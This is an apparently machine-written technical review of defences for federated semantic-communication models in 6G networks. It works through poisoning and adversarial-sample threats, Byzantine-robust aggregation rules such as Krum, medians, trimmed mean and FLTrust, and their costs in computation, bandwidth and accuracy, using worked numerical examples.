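# Robust aggregation and adversarial training as defences for shared semantic models, and what they cost in bandwidth and accuracy

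## What shared semantic models are and how they can be attacked

In semantic communication, the receiver of a radio message recovers its meaning, or the part of it that a task needs, but not necessarily its exact bits. A neural network at the sender, the semantic encoder, turns an image or a sentence into a short code. Another network at the receiver, the semantic decoder, turns the code back into an image or a sentence, or into an answer such as "pedestrian ahead". Much of the research aims at 6G, the next generation of mobile networks.

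The encoder and decoder networks need more training data than a single device usually holds, so many devices train one pair together, called a shared semantic model. A malicious device can corrupt that training for all of them. Even if training is not corrupted, an attacker can craft an input that makes the model produce the wrong output. Engineers have proposed defences against both attacks, but they disagree about which ones work and how much bandwidth and accuracy to give up for them.

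### An image sent as a learned code

A phone conventionally sends a photograph in three separate steps. It compresses the image (source coding), adds redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors (channel coding), and maps the result onto radio symbols. *Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Wireless Image Transmission* (Bourtsoulatze, Burth Kurka and Gündüz, 2018) replaced these steps with a single network, made up of a jointly trained encoder and decoder. The method is known as DeepJSCC.

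The test images come from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers. The encoder, a stack of five convolutional layers, maps these to 256 complex numbers at a compression ratio of 1/12. The radio transmits those values without converting them to bits. The channel adds noise, and the decoder, whose layers mirror the encoder's, computes 3,072 pixel values from the noisy values it receives.

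For training, Bourtsoulatze and colleagues put the channel between the two networks as a layer with nothing to learn. The error in the final picture can then pass back through decoder, channel and encoder, and both networks adjust together:

$$(\theta^*,\phi^*)=\arg\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-g_\phi(\eta(f_\theta(x)))\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f_\theta$ the encoder with weights $\theta$, $\eta$ the noisy channel and $g_\phi$ the decoder with weights $\phi$. Because the weights have adapted to noise, picture quality declines gradually as the signal weakens. A digital link fails abruptly once the channel drops below the level its designers planned for, which engineers call the cliff effect. The gain in picture quality was more modest. DeepJSCC clearly beat JPEG when bandwidth was scarce and the signal weak, but on larger photographs over a steady channel it beat the newer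 JPEG2000 only when the signal was very weak and bandwidth was low.

Strictly speaking, that formula measures pixel errors, not meaning. Later designs add a task. In *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) sent images of handwritten digits and attached a classifier to the decoder's output. Their training penalised the encoder and decoder whenever the classifier recognised the digits too poorly. The meaning is then the digit itself, so a slightly blurred 7 counts as a success if the classifier still recognises it as a 7.

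Many systems also have a shared knowledge base. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as context that both ends share, such as a graph of entities and their relations. This context helps the decoder reconstruct what the sender left out. *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for road traffic, in which a regional control centre stores maps and traffic rules, roadside units store local news such as closures, and each vehicle keeps its own trajectories private.

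The encoder, decoder and knowledge base can all fail while the radio link works perfectly. The receiver then gets the wrong meaning even though every symbol arrives and the encryption holds. The error rates that network operators usually monitor would look normal.

### One round of shared training

A decoder can read only a code it has learned, so devices that communicate need matching networks. In Pan and colleagues' design, a vehicle that comes within range of a roadside unit requests a suitable encoder and decoder from it, so each pair of vehicles does not have to train its own. The vehicles also help train these networks. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Domain Federated Semantic Communication with Global Representation Alignment and Domain-Aware Aggregation* that pooling images on a central server would take a lot of bandwidth and raise privacy problems. Both groups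 use federated learning, in which each device keeps its data and sends only what it has learned from them.

A device with little data can gain a lot from sharing an encoder. Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2026), in *Federated Learning for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel*, paired a transmitter that had 1,000 training images with one that had 50,000. The transmitter with less data reached 40% accuracy on its own and 80% with a shared encoder. Its partner's accuracy fell slightly, from 82.1% to 80.8%. The experiment had only two participants, both honest, and each had a private last layer in its encoder, but it shows why devices would want to join.

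The standard method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. The participating devices are the clients, and a server coordinates them. Applied to a semantic model, one round goes like this:

1. The server picks a group of clients at random and sends them the current weights of the encoder and decoder.
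2. Each client runs its own images through encoder, noisy channel and decoder, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, often for several passes over its data.
3. Each client sends back its new weights or, what amounts to the same thing, the change in them. This is its update.
4. The server averages what it receives, counting each client in proportion to the number of images it holds.

In symbols, if client $m$ has $D_m$ of the $D$ images in total and returns the weights $\theta_m$, the new shared model is

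$$\theta^{\text{new}}=\sum_m \frac{D_m}{D}\,\theta_m .$$

McMahan and colleagues found that averaging the weights of neural networks doesn't give a good network when they start from different random weights. When two networks start from the same weights and then train on different data, the average can be better than either, so the server starts every round by sending everyone the same model.

The 2016 paper explicitly excluded clients that "send corrupted updates", and plain averaging offers no protection against them. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, nine of them want to raise some weight by 0.01, and the tenth reports a change of −1. The average change is −0.091, about nine times as large as what the honest clients wanted and in the opposite direction. The server puts no limit on the size of a reported change, so it would also average in a report of −100. Researchers call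 a client that may send anything, through malice or a fault, a Byzantine client, and usually assume that some number $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine.

### Poisoned updates

A poisoned update is one that someone has deliberately made harmful. Pan and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, in which malicious vehicles upload noisy gradients to make the model worse for everyone, from targeted attacks, which make the model misrepresent particular categories while representing the others normally.

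A backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary accuracy tests can miss it. *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (2022) describes the basic version, in which the attacker alters a few pixels in a small portion of the training images and relabels those images. The trained model handles ordinary pictures correctly, but a picture with the altered pixels, known as the trigger, reaches the receiver with the attacker's chosen meaning. The attack works better over a better link, because a cleaner signal also delivers the trigger more faithfully. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026), the trigger is a radio waveform instead of a patch of pixels, and it corrupts one transmitter's messages without affecting another's.

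A client can produce a poisoned update by training on corrupted data or by editing the weights directly. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Semantic Communication Networks*, treat these as separate attacks, data poisoning and model poisoning. For the server the difference matters less than it might seem, since in either case it receives a long list of numbers and has to decide whether to use them. (Attackers can also plant false facts in the knowledge base. The remedies that Guo and colleagues suggest there are access control and tamper-proof records, which is a different line of work from protecting the training.)

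The server's decision is hard because honest clients' updates also differ. Their data are heterogeneous, and one user's photographs are not a fair sample of everybody's. Working with photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Nguyen and colleagues trained a DeepJSCC model on cartoons alone. It reproduced cartoons well but covered photos and paintings in coloured noise. In shared training, a client that has only sketches will pull the weights in a direction that does not suit clients with photos. Its update is honest but looks unusual, so a server that discards unusual updates may lose its only source of sketches. Theorists measure this spread between clients as $(G, B)$-gradient dissimilarity.

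### Crafted inputs after training

The other threat comes when the model is in use. A semantic adversarial sample is an input, or a received signal, with a slight change that makes the model convey the wrong meaning. The attacker doesn't change the weights, so even a model trained entirely by honest clients is vulnerable.

In the 2022 experiments, Sagduyu and colleagues attacked their digit system in two places. At the source, an attacker can put a small deceptive object in front of the camera. They simulated this by using the gradients of the whole chain to work out which way to shift each pixel to raise the classifier's error. A shift of strength 0.3 cut accuracy to 11%, hardly better than guessing among ten digits. They stress that the reconstructed picture stayed close to the original, with a mean squared error of 0.09. That is a generous reading, because the error was nearly five times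 the 0.019 measured without an attack, and a shift of 0.3 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1 is visible to the naked eye.

Their other attack makes a slighter change and goes over the air. The attacker transmits a weak signal that adds to the legitimate one at the receiver. A crafted signal sharply reduced accuracy at power levels where an ordinary jammer's random noise did little. Combining it with a mild change to the image (strength 0.1) made the attack stronger.

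The attacker needs the model's weights to compute these gradients. The weights of a secret model might be hard to obtain, but in plain FedAvg the server sends the full model to every client it selects. The same malicious client could poison the training and later craft adversarial samples. A defence against one attack does not necessarily stop the other. Screening updates does not protect an honestly trained model from crafted signals, and averaging in poisoned updates can still corrupt a model hardened against those signals.

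### Bandwidth in use and bandwidth in training

Much of the appeal of semantic communication is that it saves bandwidth, but the literature often uses "bandwidth" for two different quantities. One is the data a device sends when it uses the finished model, such as the 256 symbols in place of 3,072 pixel values. The other is the data clients send while they train the model. McMahan and colleagues expected this training traffic to be the main constraint on federated learning, with phones uploading at 1 megabyte per second or less.

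A rough calculation shows how much the bandwidth used to train a shared model can differ from the bandwidth it saves when sending images. In the shared encoder of Sagduyu and colleagues from 2026, a single layer connects 8,192 inputs to 1,024 outputs and so has about 8.4 million weights. At four bytes per weight, a client uploads 34 megabytes a round for this layer alone, or 3.4 gigabytes over the 100 rounds of their experiment. A raw CIFAR-10 image takes about 3 kilobytes. Even if the finished model used no bandwidth to send images, a client would have to send over a million of them to save as much data as it had uploaded. Fewer images would be needed if they were real photographs, which are much larger, and clients can compress their updates, but a saving in training doesn't imply a saving in sending images, or the reverse. Sagduyu and colleagues report halving the channel uses for two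 transmitters. This saving arises during training, because both transmitters send their image codes at the same time.

Screening client updates can change what clients send in each round of training, but it doesn't change the length of the code the trained model produces for each image. A defence that needs a longer code uses more bandwidth for every image sent while the model is in service.

### Robust aggregation and secure aggregation

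Robust aggregation and secure aggregation are different techniques despite their similar names. Robust aggregation combines the updates by a rule that limits the influence of any minority, and Krum is the best-known example. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one. This privacy is needed because, as McMahan and colleagues note, an update in some simple language models reveals exactly which words the user typed.

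But secure aggregation does not filter out poisoned updates. In the ten-client example above, the server would compute the same harmful result, −0.091, and could no longer see which client had caused it. Guo and colleagues treat secure aggregation as a form of robust aggregation, writing of "robust aggregation methods such as secure aggregation protocols" and giving Krum as the example. Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, separate the two, listing secure aggregation under cryptography and robust learning under its own heading. Their classification is better because the two techniques conflict. Krum has to measure the distances between individual updates, and secure aggregation hides those updates from the server.

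### How far the technology has come

As of late 2026, semantic communication consists of research prototypes and early standards work. The experiments described so far are simulations on small public image sets, but Guo and colleagues mention a field test network whose builders reported 6G-level transmission over existing 4G links.

Standards bodies have begun to consider semantic communication. 3GPP, the consortium that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has completed its study of 6G requirements, and its members approved the resulting report, TR 22.870, in March (3GPP, 2026). Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, count two semantic communication use cases in that report. According to *Semantic Radio Access Networks* (2025), one semantic proposal that the 3GPP requirements group approved concerns vehicles that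 pool what their sensors perceive, which is close to the setting Pan and colleagues have in mind.

A use case describes a service that 6G might support, but leaves open how to train or protect an encoder. 3GPP agreed a timeline for its first 6G specifications only in June 2026, according to TelecomTV's *First 6G RAN study approved* (2026). *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (2026) lists several gaps that still hold semantic communication back, including the lack of testable measures of meaning, common formats for knowledge bases, and security methods light enough that their overhead doesn't exceed a small sensor's message. So there is still time to choose the defences before the standards are set.

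### Five views and four disputes

Researchers favour three main defences against poisoned updates. The first is robust aggregation. The second, favoured by Pan and colleagues among others, has the server test each update on data it trusts and drop those that perform badly. The third keeps plain averaging but adds simple limits, such as a cap on the size of an update. The usual defence against adversarial samples is adversarial training, which generates such samples during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Zhang, Shao and colleagues argue that semantic models already have much of this protection, because training on a noisy channel smooths the decoder.

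Researchers disagree on four points: whether a server can tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data, which defences remain effective in side-by-side tests, whether adversarial training still works when it is spread across many clients, some of them malicious, and how much bandwidth these defences use.

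## Screening updates with robust aggregation rules

The malicious client in the earlier ten-client example dragged the average off course. A single attacker can in fact set the average to any value, even if the server gives clients different weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this with one line of algebra. Suppose the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, where $V_i$ is the update from client $i$ and the $\lambda_i$ are fixed non-zero weights. An attacker who knows the other updates and wants the result to be some vector $U$ sends

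$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and the server gets exactly $U$. Robust aggregation rules prevent this in several ways.

### What the server needs to know

The main attraction of these rules is that they require little of the server. Some other defences, such as FLTrust, compare each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, object that servers often have no such data, and they study what a "blind" server can achieve. A roadside unit that coordinates passing vehicles could easily lack this data, since the images are on the vehicles.

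A blind server needs an honest majority of clients and, for most of the rules, an upper estimate of $f$, the number of attackers, but it doesn't have to trust any particular client. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantees hold even when the attackers know the rule, see every honest update and coordinate with each other, so the protection does not depend on a list of known attacks. Requiring an honest majority is reasonable, because if half the clients lie consistently, a server without outside information cannot work out which half to believe.

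### Medians and trimmed means

A model with a single weight can show how the rules behave. Five honest clients send changes of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. Two attackers each send −10. The plain mean of all seven is −2.13, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately, which here is 0.9. As long as attackers are a minority, the median either equals an honest value or lies between two of them, so sending −10,000 instead of −10 would not change the median. The attackers still lower it from 1.0, the honest median, to 0.9 because their values are at the bottom of the list.

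The trimmed mean discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each weight and averages the rest. If $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$ are the sorted values, it is

$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f}x_{(j)}.$$

Cutting two values from each end leaves 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, whose mean is 0.87. The server trims both ends because an attack could come from either side, so it discards the honest 1.1 and 1.4 along with the attackers' values.

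Both rules handle one weight at a time, so the result can be a combination that no client sent. The geometric median treats an update as a whole and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_y\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert y-x_i\rVert .$$

The mean minimises squared distances, so a distant client has more influence on it. The geometric median minimises unsquared distances instead, which gives every client equal influence at any distance. No formula gives the geometric median directly, so the server approximates it in repeated steps. With only one weight, it equals the ordinary median, 0.9.

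### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that would pick one of the updates the clients had sent. Two colluding attackers can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others. One sends a vector so remote that it pulls the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and the other sends that centre. Finding the tightest cluster of $n-f$ updates is more robust, but with 10 attackers among 100 clients the server would have to compare about 17 trillion clusters.

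Krum combines the two ideas. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{nearest}(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2,$$

and returns the update with the lowest score. Remote vectors no longer matter, because they are nobody's near neighbours.

In the example each client has three neighbours that count. The update 0.9 has 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1 nearby, for a score of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The update 1.0 scores 0.11, and the other honest ones score between 0.14 and 0.50. Each attacker has one partner at distance zero but then has to count two honest clients more than ten units away, and so scores 233. Krum picks 0.9. (Later theoretical papers count one more neighbour, and their version would pick 1.0. The choice between two good candidates is rather arbitrary.)

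The original proof requires $2f+2<n$, so tolerating two attackers takes at least seven clients. The server needs on the order of $n^2(d+\log n)$ operations for updates of $d$ numbers, because it measures the distance between every pair of updates. For 100 clients and the encoder layer of 8.4 million weights described earlier, that is about 84 billion elementary operations a round, a hundred times as many as a median needs. This is still a light load for a graphics processor.

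Krum uses only one client's update, so it loses the information about the data in all the others. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, with $m=5$, it selects the five honest clients and returns 1.02.

Practitioners have long preferred Multi-Krum, but its most direct form went without a proof for years. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a slower version that reruns Krum after each pick, and left open the version that scores every client once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved a guarantee for that version in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. The guarantee improves as $m$, the number of updates averaged, grows. With $n$ clients and few attackers $f$, the improvement over Krum begins once the server averages updates from about 17% of the clients, and it is largest at $m=n-f$.

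### Attacks hidden among millions of weights

Krum measures the distance between updates across all the weights together, which could let an attacker hide a large change to one weight in a large model. If honest updates differ from their average by about 0.01 in each of 8.4 million weights, two honest updates are about 41 apart. An attacker can copy the honest average, change one weight by 29, and be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other. Krum might well select this update, even though the changed weight is off by nearly 3,000 times the normal variation.

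El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault described this weakness in 2018 and proposed Bulyan to fix it. Bulyan first runs Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each weight, it averages the $n-4f$ selected values closest to their median, so an extreme value in a single weight drops out. Its computation is of order $n^2d$, like Krum's, but it needs at least $4f+3$ clients. With two attackers it would need eleven clients, so it could not run on the seven-client example.

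DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, looks for coordination instead. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed it in 2021 on the reasoning that attackers who push together stretch the cloud of updates in one direction. The server subtracts the mean $\mu$ from each update, computes the direction $v$ along which the updates vary most (the top singular vector), and scores each client by

$$s_i=\langle x_i-\mu,\;v\rangle^2 .$$

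It removes the highest scorers, repeats this on several random samples of the weights, and averages the updates from clients that were never removed. With a single weight there is only one direction, and the two attackers have the highest scores. Removing them gives an average of 1.02.

Some researchers consider such spectral methods too slow for large models. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, say earlier ones take $d^2$ operations or more, which would be 70 trillion for the layer above. This objection applies less to DnC, because a sample of $b$ weights gives a table of only $n$ by $b$ numbers, and finding its main direction takes around $n^2b$ operations.

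Centred clipping keeps every client but caps its pull. The server starts from a guess $v$, usually the previous round's result, and moves it by the average of the clipped differences:

$$v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i-v\rVert}\Big).$$

No client can shift the result by more than $\tau/n$, and the computation is only of order $nd$. This rule measures an update's length from $v$, whereas ordinary norm clipping measures it from zero. With $v=1.0$ and a radius $\tau$ of 0.5, the seven-client example gives 0.87. With $v=0$ it gives 0.21, because the rule then clips the honest clients' updates too. The rule therefore depends on a good starting guess, and an attack that spoils one round's result also spoils the starting point for the next. The radius seems to matter less. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) reports good accuracy for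 radii from 0.1 to 1,000, even without the momentum described below.

### Measuring the rules on one scale

Each of these rules originally came with its own kind of guarantee, which made them hard to compare. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a common measure, $(f,\kappa)$-robustness. A rule $F$ satisfies it if, for any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

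$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\;\le\;\kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the group's average. The left side is the squared error of the rule if $S$ is the honest group. The right side is the variance within that group, times the robustness coefficient $\kappa$. The inequality must hold for every possible $S$ because the server doesn't know which group is honest. A smaller $\kappa$ is better, and the bound on the final training error grows in proportion to it.

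In the example, the variance of the honest updates is 0.054. The median differs from the honest average by 0.12, so its squared error is 0.27 times the variance. The plain mean's squared error is 185 times the variance, and attackers can make that ratio as large as they like, so the mean has no finite $\kappa$.

The table lists the coefficients that the two groups proved, with their values for 10 attackers among 100 clients. The figures for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues and the others from Allouah and colleagues. Neither paper derives a coefficient for Bulyan, centred clipping or DnC.

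| Rule | Server's cost | Upper bound on κ | Value for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $dn^2$ | $5.83\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 6.56 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=n-f$ | $dn^2$ | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2f}{n-f}}+\tfrac{f}{n-f}\Big)^2$ | 2.62 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $dn$ | $4\big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 5.06 |
| Geometric median, to precision ε | $dn+d/\varepsilon^2$ | $4\big(\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\big)^2$ | 5.06 |
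| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 0.84 |
| Limit for any rule | | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | 0.125 |

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose that $n=7$ clients include $f=2$ attackers, and that five clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are the attackers, the honest clients agree perfectly, their variance is zero, and the rule has to return exactly 0. But the attackers might equally be two of the clients that sent 0. The honest average is then 0.4 and the honest variance 0.24. The server has received the same seven numbers, so it still returns 0, and its squared error of 0.16 is two thirds of the variance, which equals $f/(n-2f)$. The median's 0.27 in the earlier example does not contradict this, since $\kappa$ describes the worst possible inputs. The limit rises steeply as attackers approach half the clients. Among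 100 clients it is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49.

The trimmed mean comes closest to this limit. Krum and the two medians cannot approach it even when attackers are very rare. Suppose 500 honest clients send −1, another 500 send +1, and one attacker also sends +1. Krum and both medians return +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1, so $\kappa$ is at least 1, while the limit for one attacker among 1,001 clients is about 0.001.

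However, these coefficients do not reliably rank the rules, because most are upper bounds that later work may lower. Bareilles and colleagues, for example, reduced a factor of 6 to 5.83 for Krum. They leave open how tight the figures for the medians and the trimmed mean are. A worst-case measure can also be a poor guide to how a rule performs under particular attacks. In Allouah and colleagues' tests on digit classification, the trimmed mean fell to 27% accuracy under its most damaging attack, compared with 58% for the geometric median.

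### Mixing updates before aggregation

Every rule in the table is more accurate when honest updates vary less, so the server can also try to reduce that variance before applying a rule. Karimireddy and colleagues do this with bucketing. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of size $s$, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to Krum, a median or another rule. Averaging reduces the expected variance between honest buckets by a factor of $s$. But one attacker corrupts a whole bucket, so the malicious fraction can also grow by a factor of $s$. With 100 clients, 10 attackers and buckets of two, up to 10 of the 50 averages are corrupted, which raises the malicious fraction from 10% to 20%. With $n$ clients and $f$ attackers, $s$ can be at most $n/2f$ to keep attackers out of at least half the buckets. For two attackers among seven clients, that limit is less than two,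 so the server can't use bucketing.

Allouah and colleagues criticise the method for its reliance on luck. Some shuffles put similar updates into the same bucket and hardly reduce the variance, and attackers can do most damage in those rounds. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces every update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included:

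$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f}x_{i:j},$$

where $x_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $x_i$. In the seven-client example, the five nearest updates to any honest client are the five honest ones, so all five become 1.02. Each attacker's −10 becomes −3.48. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 1.02, the exact honest average.

The example flatters the method, since the attackers in it are so far away. In general, mixing turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into at most

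$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

With one attacker among 100 clients, mixing lowers Krum's guarantee from 5.89 to 0.56. With ten attackers the guarantee rises from 6.56 to 6.72, which is no improvement. The proven benefit is therefore limited to cases where attackers are fairly rare. In practice mixing seems to help well beyond that range. With 4 attackers among 17 clients, it raised Krum's accuracy under the most damaging attack from 10% to 70% on the digit task. Mixing takes about as much computation as Krum, because the server again has to compare every pair of updates. Bucketing followed by a median avoids these comparisons and may suit a server with many clients.

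### Small deviations that add up

Attackers who send −10 are easy to exclude. They can do better by staying within the honest range, which is the well-known weakness of robust aggregation. Suppose the two attackers in the example both send 0.7, the same as the lowest honest client. The median is still 0.9 and the trimmed mean still 0.87, so the subtle attack works exactly as well as the crude one against these two rules. It works better against Krum, which returns 0.7 because the three identical updates each have a score of only 0.04. The weight then moves about 30% less than it should, and the attackers' value doesn't look suspicious because an honest client sent the same number.

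If the honest average is small compared with the spread, a deviation like this can reverse the direction of training. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1. Any two malicious values below −0.1 would have the same effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, attribute the problem to the guarantees, which for most rules limit how far the result is from the honest mean but do not ensure that it points the same way.

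A Little Is Enough, an attack from 2019, shifts every weight by a small amount. The attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values for each weight and send $\mu-z\sigma$. They choose $z$ so that they and the honest clients with even lower values together form a majority, which places the attackers' value at the median. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, they need 31 of the 80 honest ones, which gives a $z$ of about 0.29. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack gets past Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

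A shift of 0.29 standard deviations is too small to detect in any one round, but it has the same sign every time, so after 100 rounds it adds up to 29 standard deviations. An honest client's random errors partly cancel over the same period and typically add up to only 10. Karimireddy and colleagues note that such attacks broke most earlier defences and can eventually make training diverge.

There was already a hint of the problem in the original theory of Krum, whose guarantee requires the true gradient to be longer than a client's typical error by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For 10 attackers among 100 clients, the factor is about 21. Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, but the error from training on small random batches does not, so the condition is bound to fail eventually. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can then hide their updates in the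 noise.

### Momentum as a memory of past rounds

The reply to this attack is to give the clients, and through them the server, a memory. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients, its momentum, and sends that instead of the latest gradient $g_t$:

$$m_t=\beta\,m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_t .$$

The message is no longer than before, so this uses no extra bandwidth. With $\beta=0.9$, a client's momentum is nine tenths of its previous value plus one tenth of the new gradient. The random errors of successive rounds largely cancel, which reduces their variance to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)=1/19$ of its original value and makes the standard deviation 4.4 times smaller.

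A consistent bias does not cancel in this way. If honest clients hold similar data and the model changes slowly, attackers who deviate by 0.29 standard deviations among raw gradients deviate by 1.25 among momentums. With $\beta=0.99$ they deviate by 4, which makes them clear outliers. They can stay hidden by deviating less, but then they do correspondingly less damage.

Some memory of this kind is necessary. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that any method that ignores which client sent each update leaves an error proportional to the share of attackers times the noise variance. Their own analysis finds much the same for the rules in the table. Without momentum, noise leaves an error that further training cannot remove; momentum eliminates this error but does not speed up training. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) reports that momentum had become the leading approach to Byzantine-robust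 learning.

The same paper notes that, with memory, a client's past misbehaviour can keep influencing training after the client has become honest. Vehicles and phones can have the opposite problem of missing or outdated history, because the server picks a different group of clients each round. A car that takes part once has no history to average, so its momentum is as noisy as a single gradient. A phone that returns after fifty rounds brings momentum computed on a much older model.

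Momentum also smooths out only the random differences between clients. Differences that come from the data, such as those between sketches and photographs, remain however long each client averages. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Distributed Learning* that reducing the noise does not help much in that case.

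## Testing updates against trusted data

All the rules described so far compare the clients' updates with one another, so the server has to assume that most clients are honest. A server with trustworthy data of its own can instead apply an update to a copy of the model and check whether the model gets better or worse on those data. Six attackers among seven clients would control any median, but they could not make a harmful update score well on images they had no access to.

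The test could also help honest clients with unusual data, such as the client that has only sketches. If the server's own images include some sketches, the test can show that this client's update improves the model, and the server can keep the update.

### FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a "root dataset" of about 100 examples, few enough for a company's employees to collect and label by hand. Each round then goes as follows:

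1. The server trains the current model on the root dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$.
2. It computes the cosine of the angle between $g_0$ and each client's update $g_i$. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposed.
3. It sets negative cosines to zero. The result is the client's trust score.
4. It rescales every client's update to the length of $g_0$.
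5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In symbols,

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i,\qquad TS_i=\max\!\Big(0,\frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\Big).$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Two honest clients send (4, 3) and (0, 10), which get trust scores of 0.96 and 0.8. One attacker sends (−30, −40), which points in the opposite direction to the server's update and scores zero. Another sends (100, 0), which scores 0.6 and is scaled down to length 5, becoming (5, 0). The plain average of the four updates is (18.5, −6.75), while FLTrust gives (2.90, 2.92). Without the attackers, FLTrust would give (2.18, 3.91), so the second attacker still has some influence, but the model moves in roughly the right direction.

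Rescaling also lengthens short updates, on the theory that these are more likely to come from honest clients. The server leaves its own update out of the average because its 100 examples are a poor sample of everyone's data. When Cao and colleagues included it with full trust, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error on handwritten digits from 7% to 94%. The error was about as high when they kept the negative cosines.

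A server with trusted data can still benefit from its clients' updates. In the same digit experiments, training on the root dataset alone left an error of 21%, compared with 5% when clients contributed. The dataset's hundred images are too few to train an accurate model, but they can be enough to judge whether a client's update points in a good direction.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the error stays bounded for any number of malicious clients, and in their digit tests FLTrust worked with up to 90% of clients malicious. But the proof requires a loss function with a single, bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have, and it assumes that the root data and all the clients' data come from the same distribution. The bound also grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $|D_0|$ the size of the root dataset. For the encoder layer of 8.4 million weights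 and a root dataset of 100 examples, this factor is about 290, so the guarantee is of little use for a semantic model.

FLTrust checks an update's direction, which is only a rough guide to its effect. An update can teach the model to confuse two categories and still point mostly the right way, because it otherwise trains the model properly. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *FLShield*, with 40% of clients relabelling one class of CIFAR-10 images as another. The model trained with FLTrust made the attackers' chosen mistake on 35% of that class, compared with 42% under plain averaging.

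### Borrowing the clients' data

Several defences have clients test the updates, since they already hold plenty of suitable data. In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019), by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, the server averages the updates in small groups and sends each averaged "sub-model" to a few clients, who report whether it classifies their own examples correctly. Grouping reduces the number of downloads and makes it harder for an evaluator to reconstruct anyone's data. If clients hold different classes, each first tells the server which classes it has enough examples of, and the server picks suitable evaluators.

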